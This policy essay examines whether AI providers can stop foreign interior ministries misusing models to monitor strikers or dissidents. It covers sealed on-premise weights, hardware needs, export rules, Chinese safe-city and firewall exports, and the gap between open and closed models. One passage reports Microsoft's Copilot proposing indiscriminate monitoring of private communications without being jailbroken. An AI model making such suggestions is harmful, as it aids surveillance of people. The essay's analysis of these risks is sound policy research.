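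Offline use weakens the seal in a different way, because a provider's decision to stop renewals reaches the machine only if someone carries it in. An end date already built into the key still applies, as long as nobody has tampered with the clock. In the worked example in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the sealed machine connects to a key service run by the security company Fortanix. An air-gapped site can also work, but it needs a key service inside the building and the chip makers' verification data in advance. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes how to load the certificates that a machine with AMD processors would otherwise fetch from AMD.

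Both sides also depend on the chip maker. In NVIDIA's design, the check fails if the certificates behind it have expired or if the maker has revoked them. If a French provider delivered a sealed model to run on American chips, an order from the US government to the chip maker could presumably stop the model at its next restart, even if the French company and government both objected. Data stored on site would delay the effect.

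Sealing slows a model only slightly. The survey reports a loss of under 7 per cent for a small language model and almost none for a larger one, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that changes to software and settings remove most of the remaining slowdown. Performance therefore no longer justifies a provider's choice of ordinary transfer over sealing.

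### What companies offered in 2026

Google already puts its Gemini models on customers' premises, and in April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would do so too. It would supply Gemini on a single sealed server with eight accelerators, owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the model is held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down, records a marker and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

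Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the server needs a brief private connection to Google to load a new version. Customers who can never connect get a replacement server. He didn't say how a disconnected server recovers its model after a power cut. If it needs something from Google or Cirrascale each time, that company could refuse to provide it; otherwise, the customer could keep the version it has indefinitely. He named small countries where Google has no data centre as a market. A foreign provider would have the fewest staff there and know the least about who the customer is.

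Other companies are following. NVIDIA said in May that SpaceXAI would bring its models to customers' own Dell servers with the weights sealed, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a sealed speech product from Deepgram and Fortanix for regulated sites. Together, a sealed speech model and a sealed language model would cover all of the interception unit's work. On 2 December, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Anthropic's models were also moving onto customers' sites. NVIDIA promotes sealing as protection for the provider's intellectual property and the customer's data. Control over how the customer uses the model would be a by-product, and a provider would have to write it into the contract and the key service's conditions.

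Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere built much of their business on installing models where the customer wants them. Mistral advertises models that customers "own and control" and released the weights of Mistral Large 4 for download on 29 October, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported.

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Canada's government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August 2025 about using its AI in public services. In both cases the buyer is the provider's home government, so neither deal shows what the companies would ask of a foreign police force. The public descriptions mostly cover where the data is stored and who runs the machines, and include little about what happens if the models are abused.

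Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of its current model, for download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission and does not restrict what the model is used for. An interior ministry that used the model to sort strikers' calls would not breach the licence.

Cohere has also moved towards sealing, though for a service that it hosts. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company's single-customer service hides data from Cohere itself. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything. A customer would be more likely to accept a sealed model on its own site if it could inspect the software in the same way. Inspection would also show the customer exactly which requests a built-in classifier counts.

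### How little hardware the sorting needs

Chips are the obvious means of control outside the model, because a recipient can copy weights but not accelerators. How much control they provide depends on how many accelerators the work requires.

At a million calls an hour, the ministry's system would process 14.4 billion tokens a day, or about 167,000 a second. NVIDIA reported in March 2025 that a server with eight of its Blackwell accelerators could generate more than 30,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model of 671 billion parameters. That is 3,750 for each accelerator:

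- 167,000 ÷ 3,750 ≈ 45 accelerators, or six servers

If a server costs $500,000, the whole purchase costs about $3 million. The United States has agreed to authorise up to 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company alone, more than 2,000 times as many as this purchase includes.

The table varies two of the assumptions behind the result, peak traffic and processing speed. Traffic would peak in the evening, perhaps at three times the average, unless analysts could wait until morning. Processing would be faster with a newer chip or a smaller model, and slower with an older chip or badly configured software.

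| Tokens a second per accelerator | Accelerators at the average rate | Accelerators at an evening peak of three times the average | Share of one accelerator for the organised-crime unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 500 | 28 per cent |
| 3,750 | 45 | 134 | 7 per cent |
| 10,000 | 17 | 50 | 3 per cent |

Even the worst case, 500 accelerators, is a small order compared with the Gulf deals. The middle row probably overstates the need, because NVIDIA's figure is for tokens the model writes. Sorting is mostly reading, which takes less computing per token. At the 150,000 calls an hour that Unit 8200 may have averaged, the work would fit on seven accelerators, less than one full server.

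A million three-minute calls contain 50,000 hours of speech. If one accelerator can transcribe between 500 and 2,000 hours of speech in an hour, the ministry needs another 25 to 100 accelerator-hours for transcription. Transcribing the calls could therefore take more computing than sorting them.

For the organised-crime unit, the size of the model matters more than the number of calls. Mistral Large 4 needs a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and the server that NVIDIA tested with Fortanix has eight accelerators with about 760 gigabytes in total. If the ministry compresses the parameters to half a byte each, the model fits on one such server, which would be idle most of the day. A smaller model would run on a single accelerator.

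Withholding chips is therefore a poor way to stop this abuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if inspectors have certified how they regulate the most advanced AI, backed by a registry of individual chips, random audits and control features built into the hardware. He aims to control the training of new frontier models, which he expects could take tens of millions of accelerators by 2030. A scheme designed for that scale would easily miss the ministry's 45 chips. It could still matter to a government that wants its own AI industry if the inspectors' conditions covered police use, but Belfield does not propose that.

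### Engineers, updates and an ageing model

The provider has some leverage while its engineers set up the system. Before the ministry can use the model to sort calls, someone has to connect it to the interception system, adapt it to the local language and test whether it ranks urgent calls first. Until that work is finished, the provider can withdraw its engineers and leave the ministry with a system that doesn't work. The engineers also see the model's instructions, so they might ask about a category for demonstrations if the ministry added one during setup. Once the system runs, a few local administrators can maintain it, and the provider loses its leverage and can no longer see the instructions.

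How much updates matter depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier. A police hacking team with a transferred model would soon see how far its model had fallen behind, and might behave better to get the next version.

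Withholding newer models gives the provider no control of this kind over a unit that uses the transferred model to sort call transcripts. Suppose the model puts 95 of every 100 urgent calls at the top of the queue. Two years later it will still find about 95, while a newer model might find 98. An official would accept missing those three calls to stay free to monitor a strike committee. The unit would be hurt if the committee's members moved to encrypted calls, but a newer model wouldn't help because there would be no transcripts to sort.

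### American export rules on weights

The United States tried for a few months to control model weights as a class of goods. In December 2024, while officials were still drafting the policy, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described three camps in the debate. Supporters of control wanted to keep advanced chips and weights among close allies, partly because a host state with physical access could steal weights more easily. Supporters of diffusion wanted to sell widely before Chinese companies did. A third group wanted to trade access for concessions.

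Winter-Levy lists misuse by authoritarian regimes among the risks of exporting AI. But none of the concessions he describes for the third group concerns how a buyer's police treat its population. They include military bases, votes at the United Nations, tighter cybersecurity and distance from Huawei.

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its three tiers gave eighteen close allies preferential access, placed near-total restrictions on countries under an arms embargo, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import.

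Many models that a police force could use would have fallen below the threshold. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which the Israeli military used through Azure, took 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. An interior ministry in any tier could have received the weights of a model that size without the new classification applying. The rule also did not cover open-weight models of any size.

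The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 still gives the Commerce Department authority to act, which it used for its short-lived June 2026 order to Anthropic. Control now depends on individual decisions. The department can send a particular company a letter requiring it to get a licence, or put a particular buyer on the Entity List. Otherwise, an American provider could probably deliver closed weights to the interior ministry of a country not under embargo without needing official approval.

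Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on weights with American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread. Washington had largely dismantled those controls by 2000. They add that China could restrict its own companies' future models. A ministry would still have the versions it had copied before a new Chinese rule.

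## Safe-city exports: evidence from installed surveillance systems

Few governments have run a foreign provider's language model on their own machines for long enough to show how the provider reacts to misuse. Police surveillance systems have a longer history. Since about 2010, foreign companies have installed camera networks for police in dozens of countries and have often maintained them for years. A company that maintains a system usually learns something about how the police use it, and can let it break down. The conduct of these companies is probably the best available evidence of what an AI provider might do if its engineers were still working in an interior ministry that had started to track a strike committee.

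### What a safe-city package contains

According to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*, a safe-city package often includes thousands of cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and a control room from which police can follow people through public places in real time. The institute, a British research body known as IDS, has studied these systems across Africa. A typical one works like this:

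1. Cameras send video over fibre or mobile links to a data centre.
2. Software picks out each face and turns it into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.
3. The software compares each new list with those in a police database, such as one built from photographs of wanted people.
4. If two lists are similar enough, an alert with the camera's location appears on an operator's screen.
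5. The system stores the video and the matches, so an officer can look up later where a person or a car has been.

The police decide whose photographs go into the database. An officer could add the 30 members of a strike committee in a few minutes, and the vendor would have no particular reason to notice.

Buyers often borrow the money from the vendor's home country. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, tied to buying Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026, according to ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command. Chinese systems also cost 30 to 40 per cent less than Western rivals, according to *China’s Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Center for Strategic and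 International Studies.

After handover, the police or a state emergency service usually staff the control room. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited an IDS report on 11 African countries, explains in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that vendors also provide training and continuing technical support, and that buyers come to depend on them for maintenance, system management and upgrades. Kenya put a local phone company, Safaricom, between its police and Huawei. In all these arrangements, the vendor gives up day-to-day control but keeps sending engineers.

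How much a vendor's engineers learn about a safe-city system depends on what their company sells. Huawei and ZTE build command centres, so their staff see which agencies connect to the system. Hikvision mainly makes cameras and often sells them through installers, so it may know little beyond the size of the order.

Support doesn't always keep the equipment running. In 2010 Nigeria signed a $470 million contract with ZTE, mostly financed by China Eximbank, for a camera and communications network in its main cities. In 2019 its House of Representatives resolved to investigate why the cameras weren't working.

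### How researchers counted the systems

The best-known counts date from 2019 and 2020, and are now useful mainly as history. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Feldstein (2019) searched public records and press reports on 176 countries. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of them, including the United States and France. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Japan's NEC supplied 14 and the American company IBM 11. Such systems were in use in 51 per cent of advanced democracies, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

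That last comparison is easy to misread because a country counts the same whether it has face recognition at one airport or on every street. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objected that the index obscured how much more China uses these systems than Western democracies do, and that it often named the wrong companies as a country's key suppliers. Feldstein corrected some entries. The number of countries is probably reliable as a minimum, but the vendors' shares are less reliable.

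CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) covers only Huawei. Hillman and McCalpin searched English and Chinese sources up to September 2019, including the company's promotional material, and found 73 agreements in 52 countries. The agreements included memoranda of understanding, some of which may have led to nothing. Hillman and McCalpin report that 71 per cent of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free".

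Countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" had 71 per cent of Huawei's agreements, but they also made up about 55 per cent of all countries during the period. "Not free" countries had 27 per cent of the agreements, close to their share of all countries. "Partly free" countries were overrepresented, with 44 per cent of the agreements and about 30 per cent of the countries. Middle-income countries also had 71 per cent of the agreements, although they make up only about half of the world's economies. Hillman and McCalpin note that income seems to predict adoption as well as a freedom rating does. Huawei's typical customer was therefore a middle-income state with some political competition, where there are opponents the police could monitor.

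Political scientist Sheena Greitens (2020) traced the growth in the number of countries known to have Chinese surveillance technology. Freedom House discussed 18 in 2018, an Australian institute covered 43 in April 2019, and CSIS covered 52 that autumn. Huawei claimed in its 2018 annual report to serve over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. Greitens' own count was more than 80 countries as of late 2019, according to the Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021). Much of the rise from 18 to 80 in two years must reflect more thorough searching and wider definitions. In Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, she attributes the spread to Beijing's interests, Chinese companies' market power, and conditions in the buying countries.

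The IDS report, published in March 2026, measures spending rather than the number of countries. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) gives a total of at least $2 billion for 11 African states. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent around $350 per person, against roughly $4 in Kenya and $2 in Nigeria. The true total is higher, since governments keep some spending secret and the researchers found no figures for two of the countries. Chinese companies supplied all 11, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*, though South Korean, Israeli and American companies also sell there.

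*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses trade data and finds that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and they are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. The 2023 version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Surveillance AI imports also coincide with wider declines in the buyers' institutions. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the declines, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and weaken its courts in the same year.

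A company that receives an order from a government months after mass protests has warning from news coverage before its engineers install anything.

The evidence that safe-city systems save lives is poor. Vendors could still claim this benefit, which would make a cut-off harder to justify. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its systems covered. Hillman and McCalpin compared this with police figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. The IDS researchers found no compelling evidence in any of their 11 countries that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Crime depends on much else, so these findings can't rule out a benefit, but vendors and governments have had more than ten years to demonstrate one.

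None of these datasets records what vendors did once they learned of abuse. For that, one has to look at individual cases.

### Huawei's technicians in Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019, Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin reported in the Wall Street Journal that Huawei employees had personally helped two African governments spy on their opponents. The reporters' main sources were senior security officials who had worked with the employees.

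In Uganda, according to officials, a police cyber unit failed to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star turned opposition member of parliament. The unit asked Huawei's technicians for help, and within days they had got into his WhatsApp group. Police then blocked the rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, officials named two Huawei experts who worked in a surveillance unit at the telecoms regulator. They said the experts helped to break into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who criticised the president, and to locate the bloggers so that police could arrest them.

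Huawei rejected the Wall Street Journal's allegations as unfounded and said it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities", in a statement excerpted in Nexa's *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (2019). Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reports that the company also sent the newspaper a lawyer's letter and that the Ugandan and Zambian governments denied the story. Tredger's *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa* (2019) notes that the Journal's reporters had no evidence that executives in China knew of the help or approved it.

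The officials' account is unproven but more believable than the denials. They described their own side's conduct in detail and had little to gain by doing so, while Huawei and the two governments had obvious reasons to deny it. Zambia's ruling party also came close to confirming the arrangement when its spokesman told the Journal on the record that the regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread "fake news".

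If the officials were right, the technicians saw more than a hosted AI provider normally would, because they knew the targets' names and that they were politicians and critics. The technicians could have ended their part in the abuse by refusing to help. Huawei's headquarters could have ordered them to refuse if anyone had told it what they were doing. Microsoft had the same difficulty with its Israeli subsidiary.

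The Journal's case mainly concerns phone hacking, so it provides evidence about vendor staff but little about safe cities as products. But Uganda's cameras also came from Huawei. Police confirmed in 2019 that they were buying a $126 million network from the company. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep* reports that the police planned to connect it with the tax office, the identity authority and the immigration office. Wakabi says Ugandan authorities have since used facial recognition to identify and monitor protesters, even after the protests ended.

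### Ecuador's emergency cameras

In 2011, Ecuador began installing ECU-911, a national system that handles emergency calls and runs street cameras. Huawei and CEIEC, a Chinese state-controlled electronics company, supplied it, and Chinese loans, repaid partly in oil, covered the cost. Ecuador Times reported in 2019 that the system had about 4,500 cameras, 16 monitoring centres and some 3,000 operators.

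Ecuador's ECU-911 cameras were officially for the police, but the New York Times investigation *Made in China, Exported to the World* (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019) found that the footage also went to Senain, the domestic intelligence agency, which had followed and intimidated opponents of the former president, Rafael Correa. Kessel (2019) later described how they confirmed this: while preparing to film an interview in an unmarked Senain bunker in the Andes, he turned what he took for a dimmer switch and revealed the ECU-911 feeds. That month Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said that the previous government had used the system for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). Moreno had fallen out with Correa and had reason to blame him, but the evidence that Senain received the footage includes what the reporters saw themselves.

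It is unclear what CEIEC and Huawei knew about Senain's connection to the network. They supplied the equipment and trained the staff, so their engineers understood the network's layout, but nobody has published evidence that they connected Senain or knew who had. Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco argue from fieldwork in *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America* that Ecuadorian and Chinese actors shared control over the project, and that it was never only a surveillance system. On this view, Ecuadorians chose to send the feeds to the intelligence agency. The argument is a useful corrective to accounts in which Beijing exports repression to passive buyers.

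The vendors had no good way to stop the abuse. To block only Senain's access, they would have needed administrator accounts in the monitoring centres or the cooperation of the people who ran the centres. Ending all support would eventually have weakened the emergency number too, harming people who called for an ambulance. According to UNAM's *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, Huawei's position was that it is not responsible for how governments use its technology. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) repeats the newspaper's finding that Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola bought copies of the system.

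CEIEC's support for Ecuador's system faltered after November 2020, when the US Treasury sanctioned the company for helping Venezuela's government restrict the internet and monitor its opponents. According to autonomia.digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), the sanctions complicated repairs in Ecuador while CEIEC raised its maintenance charges and cut back technical support. The system began to deteriorate in 2022, and more than 17 per cent of the cameras stopped working. If the network still had 4,500 cameras, about 765 had failed and about 3,700 still worked. This is a rare measurement of how fast an installed system decays when its vendor's support falters. A ministry that wanted to watch a handful of opponents could have tolerated that loss for years.

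According to the same source, the closed software makes outside audits impossible and changing suppliers difficult. An Ecuadorian inspector who wanted to know whether intelligence officers were still using the feeds would therefore need the vendor's help. A company that keeps its code secret to protect its business can end up shielding a customer from scrutiny. Ecuador adopted new rules on facial recognition, data retention and oversight of AI in 2026, seven years after the newspaper's report.

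### Geedge and the exported firewall

Geedge Networks sells governments systems that filter a whole country's internet. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system, co-founded the company in 2018. Its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in internet companies' data centres and examines the traffic that passes through. Even when messages are encrypted, such equipment can often identify the app or service a person is using from the addresses, the size and timing of the data, and the way a connection opens. Operators can then block the app, slow it down or record who used it.

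The evidence comes from Geedge Networks' own files. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that they were made public on 11 September 2025 and total about 600 gigabytes, including source code, work logs and internal messages. By then, researchers and journalists had spent most of a year on some 100,000 documents. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Geedge and China's foreign ministry did not answer The Globe and Mail's questions for *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first published analysis of the firewall's code, which shows what the product can do. The logs and contracts are better evidence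 of how customers used it.

Geedge kept far more access than a camera vendor. Its employees in China managed customers' systems remotely, and the company shared data about those countries' internet users with students at MesaLab, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that it also posted engineers abroad for three to six months at a time. The customers' own staff decided what to block, but Geedge could see the results through its remote access.

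Geedge could also have ended the service, since its licences stop working when the subscription ends, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The researchers found that Geedge had set the time limit with Sentinel HASP, a licensing product from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Thales replied that Geedge's software does not rely on Sentinel to function. That may be true of the filtering itself, but it doesn't contradict the finding that Geedge used Sentinel to make customers pay on time.

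Geedge thus held the power of revocation that Cellebrite seems to have lacked in Russia. In Myanmar it used its position to serve the customer, the military that had seized power in February 2021. Geedge began work there in 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thirteen telecom providers and partners accused of deploying junta surveillance tools*, a report by the campaign group Justice For Myanmar describes equipment in 26 data centres, under the control of the junta's cyber security centre and covering some 33.4 million users. Geedge provided training, on-site engineers and long-term support, and helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and tools for getting round censorship.

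Sandvine, a Western vendor, ended its business in Pakistan under pressure from US sanctions. Geedge started work there in 2023, building on hardware that Sandvine had left behind and expanding the existing monitoring system's capabilities.

The companies that supplied Geedge's hardware knew much less. *MADLink*, an April 2026 report by the research group InterSecLab, traces 1,708 network appliances that the Taiwanese manufacturer ADLINK shipped to Geedge in 2019 and 2020. According to *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026), the appliances ended up running the gateway in Kazakhstan. ADLINK had sold them to a company in China, and an ordinary sales record would not have shown whose traffic they would filter.

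### What vendors did with the access they kept

The table sorts the cases by the three powers a provider may keep.

| Case | Monitoring | Restriction | Revocation | Known use to prevent repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Uganda and Zambia | Technicians inside the security units, if the officials' account is right | Could decline to help with a target | Could withdraw its technicians; the equipment would stay | None |
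| CEIEC and Huawei in Ecuador | Faults and network layout, seen during maintenance | None known once local staff ran the centres | Slow decay, which would also harm the emergency service | None |
| Geedge in Myanmar and elsewhere | Remote management and data on internet users | Through updates and the design of features | Licences that expire | None reported |

The vendors kept some access in every case, and the last column is empty. Other companies have cut off customers accused of repression, as Cellebrite did in Serbia and Sandvine in Belarus, but mostly after outsiders published the evidence. Even late withdrawals like these are hard to find for safe cities and exported firewalls.

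The simplest explanation is that vendors earn money from maintenance and hope to sell the next phase. If this is right, vendors from democracies should behave much the same way until they face public embarrassment. The little evidence available suggests that they do. The Intercept reported in 2019 that IBM had supplied a surveillance command centre in 2012 to Davao City in the Philippines, where human rights groups had already documented killings by death squads. IBM said it had not supplied the centre since 2012. The police had their system by then, and there is no public sign that IBM made its support conditional on their conduct.

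The vendor's home government may matter as much as commercial incentives. China officially opposes interference in other countries' internal affairs, its state banks finance many of the systems, and a laboratory of its Academy of Sciences received data from Geedge's customers. A Chinese vendor that shut down a foreign police network over human rights would be acting against its own government's policy. Sandvine, by contrast, left Egypt after the US government restricted its supplies. Both explanations predict that Chinese vendors will do nothing, but they differ for Western vendors, which faced similar commercial incentives and sometimes withdrew after a government or newspaper put pressure on them. Commercial incentives probably explain why vendors don't look for abuse, and pressure at home decides whether they act after someone else finds it.

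The column could also be empty because refusals go unreported. A vendor that refused to add a feature, or told its engineers to stay out of an interrogation unit, would seldom announce it. CSIS and the other researchers counted only deals that went ahead, so their data also omit refusals to sell. The Geedge leak is the best check on this, since internal work logs would record refusals that never reached the press. Published accounts of those files describe engineers meeting customers' requests, and none describes a refusal on human rights grounds. But Geedge, which the designer of the Great Firewall helped to found, is an extreme case, and researchers have no comparable records from Huawei or ZTE.

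A more sympathetic explanation is that an engineer on a maintenance contract can repair a server but has no authority to judge whose face belongs in the database. Local law may also permit the surveillance. None of the 11 countries in the IDS study has a legal framework that adequately protects people's rights, so an engineer who objected could often not point to a law that had been broken. This defence might apply to CEIEC in Ecuador, but it fits Zambia much less well if the Journal's sources were right, because breaking into a blogger's Facebook page goes well beyond repairs.

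### How far language models resemble safe cities

An interior ministry that installs a language model will need outside engineers at first, as Ecuador's police did, and those engineers may see the model's instructions. Judging by the safe-city record, a provider's staff can know a great deal at this stage without their employer acting on it. To do better, a provider would have to decide in advance whom its engineers should tell, and protect those who report.

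Reuse across agencies also applies to AI models. Ecuador's emergency cameras became an intelligence tool, and Uganda planned to link its police cameras with the tax office. Such reuse takes even less effort with a model, since the interior ministry's official only had to add a category, while someone had to run a video feed to Senain's bunker in Ecuador.

The customers are likely to be similar as well. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* found that 77 per cent of Huawei's deals for cloud infrastructure and online government services were in countries rated "partly free" or "not free", mostly middle-income states in Africa and Asia. A government that already keeps its police records in such a cloud could host an AI model there.

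Safe-city systems are a poor guide to what a vendor can take back after installing an AI model on-premise, because copied weights do not wear out as cameras do. Ecuador lost about a sixth of its cameras because CEIEC reduced its support, but an installed model would keep sorting calls as well as before.

Sorting phone calls also takes far less money and equipment than the installed surveillance systems did. Sorting a million calls an hour would need six servers, at a cost of about $3 million. Kenya spent at least $219 million on its surveillance systems, and Kazakhstan's filters ran on 1,708 appliances. Large projects need loans, shipments and construction, each of which gives the vendor or a government a chance to object. A police unit can buy a server or two from its ordinary budget, and it needs no new cameras or cabling because the telephone companies already copy tapped calls to it.

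A hosted model gives its provider more control than a safe-city vendor has. The provider could read everything its customers do and close one agency's account the same afternoon, which no camera vendor could do. Geedge came nearest, with remote management and expiring licences, but it used them to support the customer and collect its fees. The safe-city cases therefore give little evidence of how well API access would work under a provider determined to prevent abuse. They do give some evidence of how common such providers are, and so far they include very few.

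## Whether withholding weights prevents repression

Suppose the interior ministry buys from one of the few providers willing to cut off a police unit that spies on strikers. The provider keeps the model weights at home and sells only API access. This protects the strike committee only if four premises all hold:

1. The provider can see the abuse.
2. It is willing to act on what it sees.
3. Its contract and its home government allow it to act.
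4. The ministry has no adequate substitute for the model.

### The argument for hosted exports

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the strongest version of the argument for hosted access in its response to the Commerce Department's questions about the AI exports programme. It wants the department to support cloud services operated by American companies, and ideally to favour them for countries that are not close allies. The operators could check customers' identities, record basic patterns of computing use and revoke access. IFP says direct chip sales give up "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders".

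IFP wants these powers mainly to keep chips from reaching China and to stop uses of American AI that harm US national security. Neither purpose would cover a third country's police reading strikers' calls. IFP also wants the programme to spend first in contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt, which Sandvine left after the spyware case.

Some features that make hosted access easy to sell also weaken the argument for it. IFP recommends confidential computing to reassure buyers who worry about privacy, but a provider that can't read the ministry's instructions can't see when the ministry adds a category for people planning demonstrations. IFP also praises cloud contracts for "stickiness", meaning that customers keep paying and find it hard to leave. A provider with that income has more to lose by suspending a government.

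The record on the first three premises is poor. Microsoft learned from newspapers what Unit 8200 was storing, safe-city vendors are not known to have used their access to prevent repression, and the Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access. A determined provider could do better on all three by reviewing police customers and refusing clauses like the one in Nimbus, but it has no such influence over the fourth, because other companies decide what else the ministry can get.

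IFP's argument assumes that a government can't easily replace a technology it is denied. That premise is much stronger for chips, the subject of IFP's argument, than for models. A ministry that loses access to a model can download another, but a country can't replace American accelerators that way.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the best closed model from 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

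Other measurements are similar, though the gap varies by task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. On cyber tasks, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public scores probably overstate the ability of open models somewhat.

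For a police unit, the four-month gap between open and closed models matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. The Israeli military used GPT-4 during the war in Gaza. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the 2023 versions of GPT-4 score between 122 and 126. OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 141, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. The index doesn't test how well a model ranks intercepted phone calls in Arabic, but their lead of about 15 points or more over GPT-4 is large compared with the 8-point gap between open and closed models.

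The biggest open-weight models are hard to run. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A police unit can choose a smaller model instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

### Which surveillance tasks need a frontier model

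*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to get ideas for surveillance from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot mostly suggested ordinary language work, such as summarising, translating and judging the sentiment of texts. The researchers considered the answers a failure, but these are the tasks an interception unit needs done. Copilot also proposed monitoring private communications indiscriminately, even though nobody had tried to bypass its safeguards.

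A case from February 2025 shows how little surveillance work depends on the strongest models. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users were writing sales pitches and debugging code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities, as *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) says that the tool ran on other companies' models. One was Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Nover in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*.

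OpenAI's monitoring caught the developers only because they brought their code to ChatGPT. The ban took away their assistant for debugging and writing, but it could not affect the copy of Llama that did the surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the wider point that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work.

| Task | How open-weight models compare | What withholding the newest closed model achieves |
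|---|---|---|
| Sorting, summarising and translating calls | Well ahead of the GPT-4 of 2023 | A short delay |
| Searching social media for protest plans | Good enough in 2025, when the Chinese tool ran on Llama | A short delay |
| Transcribing speech in a small language | Depends on how many recordings the developer had | Perhaps months, until the ministry trains a model on its own recordings |
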